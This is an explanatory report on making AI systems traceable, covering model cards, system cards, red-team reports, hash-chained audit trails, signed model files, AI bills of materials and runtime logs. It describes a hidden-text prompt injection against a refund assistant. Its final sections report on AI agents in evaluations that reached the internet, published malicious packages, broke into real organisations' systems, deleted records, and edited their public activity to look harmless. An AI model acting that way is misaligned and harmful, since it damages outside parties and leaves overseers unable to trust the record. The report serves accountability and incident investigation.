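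Specialists disagree about how traceability relates to transparency. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for medical imaging, notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI made traceability one of three components of transparency, alongside explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* lists traceability, explainability and reproducibility as separate goals that documentation can support. Treating traceability as a separate goal is more useful in practice, because an organization can be traceable without being transparent, or the reverse. A hospital can keep complete records but show them only to its regulator, and a company can publish its system prompt without knowing which prompt was running on a given day.

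Traceability is also separate from reproducibility. AI companies eventually withdraw old models, so the firm may know exactly what was running in May but be unable to run it again.

Unlike provenance, which concerns one item, traceability depends on the links between items. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, describes research on "decision provenance" by Singh, Cobbe and Norval. They argue that inspecting a model is not enough for accountability, because people also need to see how data flows between organisations and what later effects each decision has.

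A complete trace can still lead back to a bad decision. Azarang uses a separate term, justifiability, for whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit a release. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) separates traceability from answerability, which depends on a human chain of responsibility. The definition by Ojewale and colleagues partly covers answerability, since it requires the names of those responsible, but the operations manager's name on an approval does not show that she read the test results.

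### Three incomplete records

Suppose the AI company publishes a 150-page description of its model, with test results and known weaknesses. The description gives the model's name but not its version, and the company updates the model every few weeks. The company has been transparent, but if the assistant misbehaves in August, the firm cannot tell whether any of the description applies to the version it was using at the time.

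Even a version number may not be enough. Azarang distinguishes labels such as "version 12", which people maintain by convention, from identifiers that a computer calculates from the contents. If the contents change, the identifier changes too, but the label may stay the same. In one system Azarang examined, the release label had been wrong for 12 releases in a row, although every calculated identifier was correct.

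Azarang then checked the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software, 27 of which serve models or agents. None of the 47 recorded by default a calculated identifier for the whole combination of model version, instructions, tools, retrieval and settings, though 16 of the 27 gave that combination a fixed version number. The survey covered only documented features, and Azarang expects its main finding to become outdated as standards develop. Azarang also cites *Silent Updates*, which studied nine model providers and seven hosting companies and found that none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one in its documentation. The firm can calculate identifiers for its own prompt and policy files, but it has to trust the AI company's label for the model.

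A firm can have the opposite problem and record every technical event but no decisions. Its logs might show that prompt 31 went live at 16:12 on a Thursday, through a shared administrator account, and that it no longer told the assistant to ask for photographs of damaged goods. If nobody wrote down who wanted the change, whether the operations manager agreed to it, or what she knew about false claims, the firm can reconstruct the components and settings but not the decision. Ojewale and colleagues describe the same gap in the tools developers use to track experiments, which record datasets, code versions and results in detail but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why.

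Explainability does not fill such gaps either. Suppose the firm also uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, to flag suspicious claims. Support staff can see that it flagged a customer because this was her first order and she asked for a refund within two days. But a contractor trained the model years ago, and nobody can identify the data. Staff can therefore explain every flag but cannot check whether the contractor's examples were typical, correctly labelled or lawfully obtained.

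*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of why such details matter. Radiologists mark organs and possible tumours on scans before a model learns from them. Their expertise may affect the quality of the markings, and so the model's performance, so the paper recommends recording everyone who worked on the data. A hospital could keep that record even if nobody can explain the model's individual answers.

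### The main documents

| Document | Purpose | Main contents | Author | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | To help people judge whether a dataset suits their purpose | Why and how people collected the data, what it contains, suitable uses, upkeep | The dataset's creators | Anyone who might train or test a model on it |
| Model card | To set out what a model is for and how well it performs | Intended uses, test results under different conditions, limitations | The model developer | System builders |
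| System card | To describe the testing and safeguards behind a release | Capability and safety tests, red-team results, remaining risks | The company releasing the model or product | Buyers, researchers, regulators |
| Technical file | To help a system builder maintain its product and account for it | Components and versions, permissions, tests, approvals, known faults | The system builder | Its own staff, and sometimes an auditor |
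| Red-team report | To let others repeat and repair the failures found | Threat model, attacks, results, gaps | The testers | The system's owner and whoever makes the repairs |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. The firm could write a half-page datasheet for the old emails it uses for testing, stating which months they came from, who removed the personal details, and that they are all in English. A colleague who read that they are all in English would know not to rely on them when the firm starts selling in Portugal.

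Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and conditions of use, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. System cards came later and are usually much longer. Their name can mislead a buyer, because many of the tests in a large AI company's system card cover the model without the safeguards in its finished products. None of the tests covers the buyer's own prompt, refund tool or policy.

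The firm has to describe those parts in its own technical file, which the law requires for some systems. The file could be a shared folder with a one-page diagram, the current prompt and policy, the model's name and release date, the permissions of each tool, and the test reports. It should also list known faults and limits, such as the rule that sends refund requests from unfamiliar addresses to support staff.

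One document can't suit every reader. Partnership on AI says a non-technical page may be enough for an average consumer but not for an audit. It also warns against disclosures so complicated that, like many terms of service, they protect the institution without informing anyone.

### What a red-team report should contain

A red-team report should allow a colleague who was not there to repeat each finding. It therefore needs the threat model and the exact inputs and replies, as well as the details that must accompany any attack success rate. Each finding should have its own number, so that people can refer to it when they repair the fault or write a regression test. The report should also list what the testers left out. Later, it should record what the owner decides to do about each finding, which may be to accept the fault without repairing it.

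The firm's report would contain one critical finding (the hidden-text email), the fault that the first repair introduced, and a note that nobody had tested the refund log.

Outsiders do not need all of this. A company may reasonably withhold the text of an attack that still works. Publishing the attack may still be unsafe after the company fixes its own product, because the same attack may work on other models, as happened in the Gray Swan competitions. The company may also withhold customers' personal data, login details, and model replies that are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for growing a pathogen.

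It is much harder to justify withholding the version tested, the number of attempts, the number and severity of the successes, or whether anyone has fixed the flaws they exposed. These facts give an attacker little help, and a buyer cannot use the report without them. The list of untested parts is a harder case because it may direct an attacker to a weak spot. The firm could show the full list to a business customer under a confidentiality agreement and publish a more general description.

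*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard. It scores AI companies on what they disclose, and one criterion is whether a company has published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce its risk evaluations. For jailbreaks, meeting this criterion in full could mean publishing working attacks. A company can reduce this conflict between reproducibility and safety by publishing its method with harmless examples and giving the full code and prompts to an independent evaluator. It should also state in the public version what it removed and why, so that readers do not take a deletion to mean that no problem was found.

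### How complete published documents are

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), the largest early study of model cards, found them weakest on the subjects that matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were least likely to complete those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, so a system builder could often learn how a model was trained but not when it was likely to fail.

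*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared model cards with a set of ethical requirements, three of which concern traceability. Meeting those three requires a complete account of the data's provenance, the development process and the materials behind the AI's decisions. The cards contained only basic version numbers and modification dates.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers fewer developers in much more detail. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern the data, labour and computing used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models, although a large overlap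 can make a test score meaningless.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, all with low scores. The nine companies they had scored in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025, so the four new companies account for roughly half of the fall. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

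A high score on the index is only weak evidence of traceability. One indicator is whether a company has published its rules for numbering and withdrawing versions, and another is whether it provides a log of changes. A company could fail both and still score 98. Good private records earn no credit, and companies that prepare their own reports for the researchers tend to score higher.

Much of a model's history remains unknown even when anyone can download the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of this kind, none of which came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

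The firm's refund assistant has more in common with the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which are prominent agents that can carry out general tasks with limited supervision. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents themselves. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. Among the fields related to safety, they found nothing for 135 of 240, or 56%.

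Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents but published capability benchmarks for nine, according to the AI Agent Index website. Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, calls this imbalance "a weaker form of safety washing".

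Some of these developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private. The researchers gave them four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer can usually read a system card for the model but has to ask the agent's developer how the agent behaved under attack.

### Whether documents change behaviour

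In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task using a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, which they opened and referred to. They raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one. This is direct evidence that a document can change what people notice, though it comes from a small group working on a single task. It does not establish that they would have abandoned the dataset at work, under pressure from deadlines and managers.

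Other researchers have tried to change how people write documents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes DocML, a tool that Bhat and colleagues presented in 2023. DocML works inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. It links each part of a model's documentation to the relevant code and prompts developers to record information as they go. Bhat and colleagues reported that the tool improved documentation quality in a laboratory study. A short study can't show whether developers would still respond to the prompts after six months.

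Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. Users may have preferred well-documented models, but the researchers did not establish that they chose more suitable models or used them more safely.

Public scoring can also affect what companies disclose. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the transparency index, the average score rose from 37 to 58 on the same 100 indicators. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes for doing so. The rise was partly due to a change in method, because the 2024 edition invited companies to submit reports and included information they had not published before. The effect also depended on companies' cooperation, and Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of those it contacted agreed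 to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

Everyday practice is less encouraging. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explainability. The developers routinely logged training results and system performance but rarely fairness measures or privacy settings. Another study in the review, of 53,925 projects, found that simple experiment-tracking tools were much more common than tools for checking a model after deployment. Nirujan and colleagues conclude that developers more readily adopt tools that help them immediately. The firm's programmer will probably keep old prompts if he needs them to undo his own mistakes, but is less likely to fill in a form that only an auditor will read.

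These studies measured what people noticed, wrote, downloaded or disclosed. None of them measured whether better documents led to fewer failures in service.

### Why documents go out of date

Nirujan and colleagues use the term "code–document drift" for the growing difference between a system and its documents. Drift occurs when people write documents by hand after development and then continue to change the code, data, model settings or environment. The risk is greater when several people share the work, since whoever changes a setting may not maintain the document. Limitations and intended uses can change with the system, so the parts of a document that a careful reader most needs can become wrong if no one updates them.

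Collecting the information automatically helps. Kalokyri and colleagues note that developers usually complete datasheets and model cards by hand after development. Their tool, AIPassport, gathers details of the data, code and training during development and gives each model an identity that others can verify. They demonstrated it on a model that marks abnormal tissue in prostate scans. But Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the studies they reviewed proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them over long periods in real services.

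Ojewale and colleagues point out that model cards, datasheets and system cards typically summarise a system as it stood at one release, and automation can't remove that limit either. Suppose the firm's technical file was accurate on 3 March. By the end of June, the AI company has updated the model twice and the firm has changed its prompt 14 times. If the firm kept the March file, it describes the assistant before those changes. If a programmer has updated the file after every change, it describes the assistant as it is in June, but the customer's complaint is about what happened on 14 May.

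The firm could keep a dated copy of every version of the file. It would then know what the assistant consisted of on 14 May, which might be enough to answer her. But if the firm was testing a new prompt on a tenth of incoming emails that day, even an accurate file would list two prompts without showing which one the assistant used when it refused her refund.

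## Linking test findings, changes and approvals in an audit trail

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that links technical events to human approvals and lets a reader detect tampering. It records which test led to a change and what evidence an approval was based on, which the firm could not learn even from a dated copy of the technical file.

### Three layers and one form of entry

The design by Ojewale and colleagues has three layers, which capture events, store them and let people use them. The capture layer is mostly small pieces of software attached to tools developers already have. A training program reports when fine-tuning starts and which dataset it uses, and a deployment tool reports when someone releases a version or changes a prompt.

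People write the other entries, at points where the work requires judgement. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each of these entries records who made the decision and why, the versions it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

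The storage layer only allows additions, so mistakes are corrected in new entries and the original entries stay visible. In the third layer, reviewers search the trail, check it for alterations and export parts of it. The trail can also record each export to show who inspected what.

Technical and human entries share the same core fields:

- an identifier for the event, its time and its type
- the system concerned and the person or program that acted
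- identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment
- free-form details
- two hashes, which protect the entry and its place in the sequence, and an optional signature.

Because the identifiers are the same throughout, a reviewer can pull out everything that happened to one deployment and read it in order. An industry can also add rules, such as requiring each deployment to be approved before it finishes. The firm could enforce that rule with a release script that does not run until it finds the approval.

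Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to try out the design. Developers add a few lines to a training script, and the library records training runs, evaluations and saved versions. Another component records hashes of the requests to a running model and of its replies. Managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations at command-line prompts, without editing the application's code. All entries go into one text file, and a checking function reports the position of the first mismatch.

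The prototype showed that existing tools and human decision-makers can write to the same trail with little extra code, but it did not test whether accountability improved. The paper's two cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a tool that drafts doctors' notes, are hypothetical, and the researchers leave testing whether a trail changes anyone's behaviour to future field experiments. They also caution that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. In the mortgage case, the bank would still have to interview staff to learn why a customer got bad advice.

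### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns text or a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function in the prototype, produces a string of 64 characters, and the same input always gives the same string. NIST's standard for these functions requires that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to its input or find two inputs with the same hash. Changing even one comma in the input will almost certainly change the hash.

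Storing a hash beside each entry would give little protection, because anyone who edited an entry could replace its hash too. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the previous one. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and hᵢ is its hash, then

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by eᵢ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, called "GENESIS" in the prototype. The software must write every entry in a standard format, since an extra space would change the hash without changing the meaning. To check the chain, a program starts at the first entry, recalculates every hash and compares each result with the stored one.

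### Five entries for the refund assistant

Even after the programmer repaired the refund tool, hidden text could still make the model request a refund. Suppose the firm starts its trail with this problem. The programmer changes the assistant's instructions to reduce those requests. The test of the refund log is still outstanding, so the operations manager grants a two-week waiver to turn automatic refunds back on without that test.

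In the table, four-character codes stand in for real hashes.

| Entry | Who and when | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programmer, 20 April | Finding F-7: hidden text makes the model request a refund in 9 of 60 runs; the tool rejects all nine | GENESIS | 4c1e |
| 2 | Programmer, 21 April | Changed instructions for F-7: prompt 20 replaces prompt 19 and says that an email can never contain an approval; nobody else reviewed the wording | 4c1e | a93b |
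| 3 | Support worker, 22 April | Retest of F-7 on prompt 20: requests in 2 of 60 runs, no payments | a93b | 07d2 |
| 4 | Operations manager, 23 April | Waiver W-1 until 7 May: refunds may resume before the log test if staff compare the log with the bank account every evening | 07d2 | e85f |
| 5 | Operations manager, 24 April | Release approval: automatic refunds on, with prompt 20, relying on entry 3 and W-1 | e85f | 61ba |

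The hashes fix the order of the entries, but the references to F-7, prompt 20 and W-1 make the trail useful. The order alone would show that the approval came after the retest, but not that the manager relied on the retest. The references also let someone who asks in June why the assistant was paying refunds while the log was untested follow entry 5 back to the waiver and its conditions. The chain does not make the waiver expire, so the firm needs a reminder or a script that looks for waivers past their end date.

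Suppose a fraud ring gets past the new instructions in May and exposes another fault in the refund tool. The programmer, worried about blame, opens the file and changes "nobody else reviewed the wording" in entry 2 to "the operations manager reviewed the wording". The checking program recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 5f70, but the hash stored in the file is a93b, so the program reports a break at entry 2.

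The programmer could replace a93b with 5f70. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would still give a93b as the previous hash, and the program would report a break there. If he corrected that too, entry 3's own hash would be wrong. To hide the edit, he would have to recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards.

### What the chain does not prove

Recalculating the hashes takes a computer a fraction of a second. If the programmer controls the whole file, he can produce a new chain in which every link is correct and entry 5 ends in, say, 2d44 instead of 61ba. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for genetic design tools and acknowledges that the system's audit log has this weakness. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation would stop someone who can write to the file but does not have the key. At a firm with one or two programmers, the same person probably has both the key and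 write access.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the operations manager regretted her waiver, she could remove entries 4 and 5, and the remaining three would pass every check, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but it can rule out truncation only if the reviewer has outside evidence of where the trail ended.

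Entries can also be lost by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool and records each decision in a hash chain. In one set of five runs, Shaw configured the database to confirm entries before it had safely stored them, then crashed it. Every run lost at least one decision that the system had already sent out, seven in total, yet every chain still passed its check. When the system stored each entry before sending out the decision, Shaw found no such loss in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault. The firm's release script should likewise save the approval before it changes the live service.

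An entry can also describe something that never happened. In Shaw's main tests, 287 requests received no answer although the chain contained a decision for each. Similarly, entry 5 shows that the manager approved a release but not that it took place, so the deployment tool should add its own entry when it finishes.

The chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. The support worker could have entered "2 of 60" without running the test. Software can also record the wrong thing, even when nobody intends to deceive. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, examined a tool that records permissions for coding agents and found that one component joined the parts of a command with spaces before hashing it. A command to delete one file called "old orders" would therefore produce the same hash as a command to delete two files called "old" and "orders". Zhou also made signed receipts that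 contradicted the log entries they cited. The checking software accepted five kinds of contradiction until Zhou added the missing comparisons.

The firm can make false entries harder to write by including in entry 3 the hash of the saved test record, which contains all 60 emails and replies. Nobody could later substitute a different record without being detected. The worker could still have invented the record in April, so a colleague should occasionally repeat a test.

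Finally, an audit trail does not include events that nobody recorded. If a programmer finds a fault and tells no one, the trail looks the same as if he had found nothing.

### Keeping the latest hash somewhere else

The firm can detect rewriting and deletion if someone outside its control holds a copy of the latest hash. On 24 April, the operations manager could email "5 entries, 61ba" to the firm's accountant. Anyone checking the trail later would recompute the hashes in order and check whether the hash of entry 5 is still 61ba.

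| What someone does later | Replay alone | Replay plus the accountant's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 2 and leaves the hashes | Detects it | Detects it |
| Edits entry 2 and recalculates every later hash | Misses it | Detects it |
| Deletes entries 4 and 5 | Misses it | Detects it |
| Adds entry 6 after the email, then deletes it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last case depends on how often the firm sends the hash. Zhou tested a 600-entry log with an outside copy of the hash taken at entry 400. The copy made it possible to detect that the log had been cut to 350 entries, but not that it had been cut to 550. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests sending a hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. The firm makes only a few entries a week, so it could send a hash after every release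 approval.

The recipient has to be independent of the people who might want to change the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon, which is a problem if their dispute is with Amazon. A customer suing the firm would have the same objection to a hash kept on the operations manager's laptop. Larger organisations can use storage that prevents changes for a set period, or a transparency log, which is a shared record that outsiders can check and that only accepts additions.

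An auditor can check a very long log without reading all of it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arrange hashes in a tree, which lets a log's owner prove that an entry is still present and that the current log extends the one an auditor saw before. In a log of a million entries, the proof that one is present needs about 20 hashes.

A permanent record can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, since a finding may contain a real customer's email. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids the conflict by storing the sensitive content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. The firm could then erase the email without breaking the chain, but could no longer show what the email said.

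### Signed model files

The firm's audit trail covers only its own actions, so the firm needs evidence about the model from its supplier. The simplest evidence is a version identifier, which the firm has to take on trust.

A digital signature provides stronger evidence for files that people download. The developer calculates a hash of the model and signs it with a private key. A buyer recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If both checks succeed, the file is the one the key's owner signed, though it may still be a bad model.

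The Open Source Security Foundation has published a specification for signing all the files in a model's directory, and NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue. But a signature offers protection only if someone checks it, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up that check themselves for the models their servers download.

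Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. A third party has usually converted the model to fit on an ordinary computer by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which is known as quantization. The developer's signature does not cover the converted file. The converter can sign it, but a dishonest converter's signature on a sabotaged file would be just as valid. To rule out sabotage, an outsider would have to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

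In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and know how to interpret a mismatch. The original parameters and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. Every collection lacked a full record of the software build that performed the conversion, and the file format has no field for one.

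The missing information can matter even when everyone is honest. The same conversion software, built with default settings for two kinds of processor, produced different files from the same model. The problem looks fixable, because once Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the model cards had omitted for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one kind of processor. Their result of zero out of 198 therefore reflects poor record-keeping and is not evidence of tampering.

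None of this helps the firm directly, because it uses its model over the internet and never receives a file to check. If it later downloads a small model to sort its email, it should record the hash of the exact file it runs.

### Bills of materials for AI

A signature identifies a file but does not show what went into it. A software bill of materials lists a product's components in a format that computers can search. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, its users can quickly find which of their products contain it. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and the relationships between them, such as which base model a developer fine-tuned.

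*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that two general formats have been formally approved: SPDX became an international standard in 2021, and the Ecma standards body approved CycloneDX in 2024. Both have begun to add fields for AI.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. The list has seven groups: the document, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, it includes the producer, version, hash, known limitations and the models it came from. If the producer gives no version, the bill's author should record it as unknown. In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) added component hashes and the author's signature to the baseline for all software, including AI. It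 notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation.

These formats are weaker on testing. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own list of security evidence with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, and found that neither explicitly covered some items, such as the results of probing a running model. A buyer may therefore receive a complete list of components without learning whether anyone tested the product by attacking it. An audit trail can link test findings to components if the entry for each finding cites the version of the bill of materials that describes the tested system.

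### How much provenance is missing

Most public models come with too little information to fill in such a list. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% had an entry in the training dataset field, and 29.6% had a base model listed. Some developers may have given the information elsewhere, and some models have no base model to list, but a program tracing a model's ancestry would stop at the empty field.

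Documentation is more complete for models that people actually use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. About 39% named a dataset and 73% named a licence. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but fields taken from model cards, such as limitations and safety risks, averaged only 20%.

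The overall score appears to partly reflect how the generating tool works, since every model had all the required fields complete and nearly every model scored exactly 40% on another group of fields. The tool also checks only whether a field is filled in, so a false dataset name would earn the same credit as a true one.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 40% of model producers and 45% of users named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's origins.

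### Linking records without sharing them

Even an AI supplier with complete records may refuse to share them because they contain trade secrets or personal data. Ojewale and colleagues propose using signed references instead. The supplier would keep its own audit trail and publish a short signed statement for each release. The statement would give the location and identifier of the relevant entry, the model version, the hashes of important files and perhaps a general attestation about testing. The firm using the model would copy that reference into its own approval entry. In a dispute, an auditor with permission to see both trails could follow the reference and check that the supplier's entry still matched the published hash.

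The method has no settled standard yet. Liu and Tsai describe one proposal for recording hashes of a model before and after conversion, but it is still an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Several institutions in one medical-imaging project have some practical experience with AIPassport, the model-identity tool built by Kalokyri and colleagues. However, those institutions shared a project and its software, whereas the refund firm is one small customer among thousands.

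A signed reference also leaves the AI company in control of the evidence. The firm can use it to detect that an entry has changed, but not to make the company keep the entry or let an auditor read it. For that, the firm would need a contract that sets how long the company keeps its records and who may inspect them, and a customer of its size may have to accept the company's standard terms.

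## Runtime logs and the reconstruction of incidents

The firm's audit trail shows who approved each version of the refund assistant, but it has no entry for the customer whose refund the assistant refused on 14 May. That day the firm was trying a new prompt on a tenth of its email. The operations manager needs a runtime log to learn which prompt the assistant used for her. Software writes this log automatically as it handles each message.

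### What a log has to record

Someone investigating her complaint in June could reconstruct the refusal from these entries.

| Item | Entry for the refusal | What the firm could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:42:07 | Which other events came first |
| System version | Model release of 6 May, its settings, refund tool version 9 | Whether an update had changed the assistant |
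| Active instructions | Prompt 24, the one on trial | Which of the two prompts applied |
| Input | The whole email, with formatting and attachments | What she asked for, and whether the email had hidden text |
| Retrieved material | Policy of 2 May: refunds within 30 days of delivery | Which rules the model had |
| Tool calls and results | Order look-up: ordered 9 April, delivery date blank | What the model knew about the order |
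| Output | A reply saying the 30 days had passed | What the firm told her |
| Human intervention | None | Whether staff had seen or changed the reply |

The parcel had arrived on 20 April, so she wrote on day 24 and was owed her money. The database had no delivery date when she wrote, and the model apparently counted 35 days from the order instead. Two days later the courier's system filled in the date. A programmer who looked up the order in June would find nothing wrong and could not explain the refusal. The log has to store what each tool returned at the time, because the same query may give a different answer later.

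The log should also include the calls that the refund tool rejects, since a run of rejected refunds may be the first sign of an attack. The firm can keep one copy of each version of the prompt and policy and log its hash with each email, instead of logging the full text every time.

### Why agents are harder to reconstruct

The assistant handles an email in a few steps, but each run in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It reached the real internet at action 30, settled on a harmful plan by action 69 and carried it out around action 1,400. An investigator who started from the harm would have to read back through more than 1,300 actions to find the decision.

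Long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. The software then replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step known as compaction, and the model continues from the summary. A log needs to include both the full text, which shows what happened, and the summary, which shows what information about it the model still had.

When several agents share a task, each agent's log may make sense only when read with the others. Suppose one agent reads a firm's emails and passes summaries to a second agent, which issues refunds. If hidden text in an email led to a refund, the text would appear only in the first agent's log and the payment only in the second's. Developers deal with this by keeping a trace, a log that numbers every step by every agent and records the number of the step that triggered it.

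A trace records only the links its designers expected. During AISI's tests in July 2026, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used these. An investigator who read only the log of a later run would see an agent picking up instructions from a public page, but would need the earlier run to learn who left them.

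Agents also leave evidence in systems their operators do not control, and the agents can sometimes change it. When somebody publicly challenged the code the AISI agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. To preserve the original wording, evaluators have to save the full content of every request the agent sends, as well as the address it went to.

### Privacy and cost

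A complete log contains a second copy of everything customers write. The firm's filter blocks replies that contain card numbers, but if a customer types her card number into an email, the log will keep it unless somebody has planned for that. Programmers who don't normally read the support mailbox may have access to the log.

Reading the log is a greater burden than storing it. If the firm receives 150 emails a day and each record takes 40 kilobytes, a year's log fits easily on a memory stick. At three minutes a record, reading it would take one of the two support staff seven and a half hours a day.

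Redaction removes personal details before most people see a record. It works best when the software replaces each person with a consistent label, such as "customer 418", so a reader can still follow that person through several messages. But redaction can also remove evidence. A tool that saved only the visible text of an email would delete the white-on-white text that made the assistant issue false refunds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between AISI and Anthropic over the July transcripts. A few researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted versions, and a larger group could read redacted ones. All the results in the investigation came from the unredacted versions.

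The firm could similarly keep original emails in a store that only two people can open and put a hash of each email in the main log. Anyone could then check that an email produced later is the one the assistant received. A hash gives little protection to short items such as phone numbers, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Sampling reduces the amount of reading, but it is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. In the AISI tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Someone who read 12 runs chosen at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten, and a 90% chance of missing the most serious one. The firm would do better to read every record in which the assistant issued an unusually large refund or the tool rejected a call, and to sample the rest.

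Deleting logs after a fixed period limits how much a thief could steal and how long customers' details stay on file, but it also limits how long the firm has to discover an incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026 and the company found it in August, so a rule that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence by then. The law sets minimum retention periods for some systems. For others, the firm might keep full emails for six months and the remaining fields for longer, and suspend deletion for any case under investigation.

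### Three disclosures in 2026

Anthropic's four incidents all occurred during exercises where a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all probably run by security companies that examine new packages. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

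Anthropic had full transcripts of what each model wrote and did, but nobody had noticed the break-ins. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The earliest incidents Anthropic found dated from April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July.

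Even this search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that group in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found the January incident in it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further case of similar severity.

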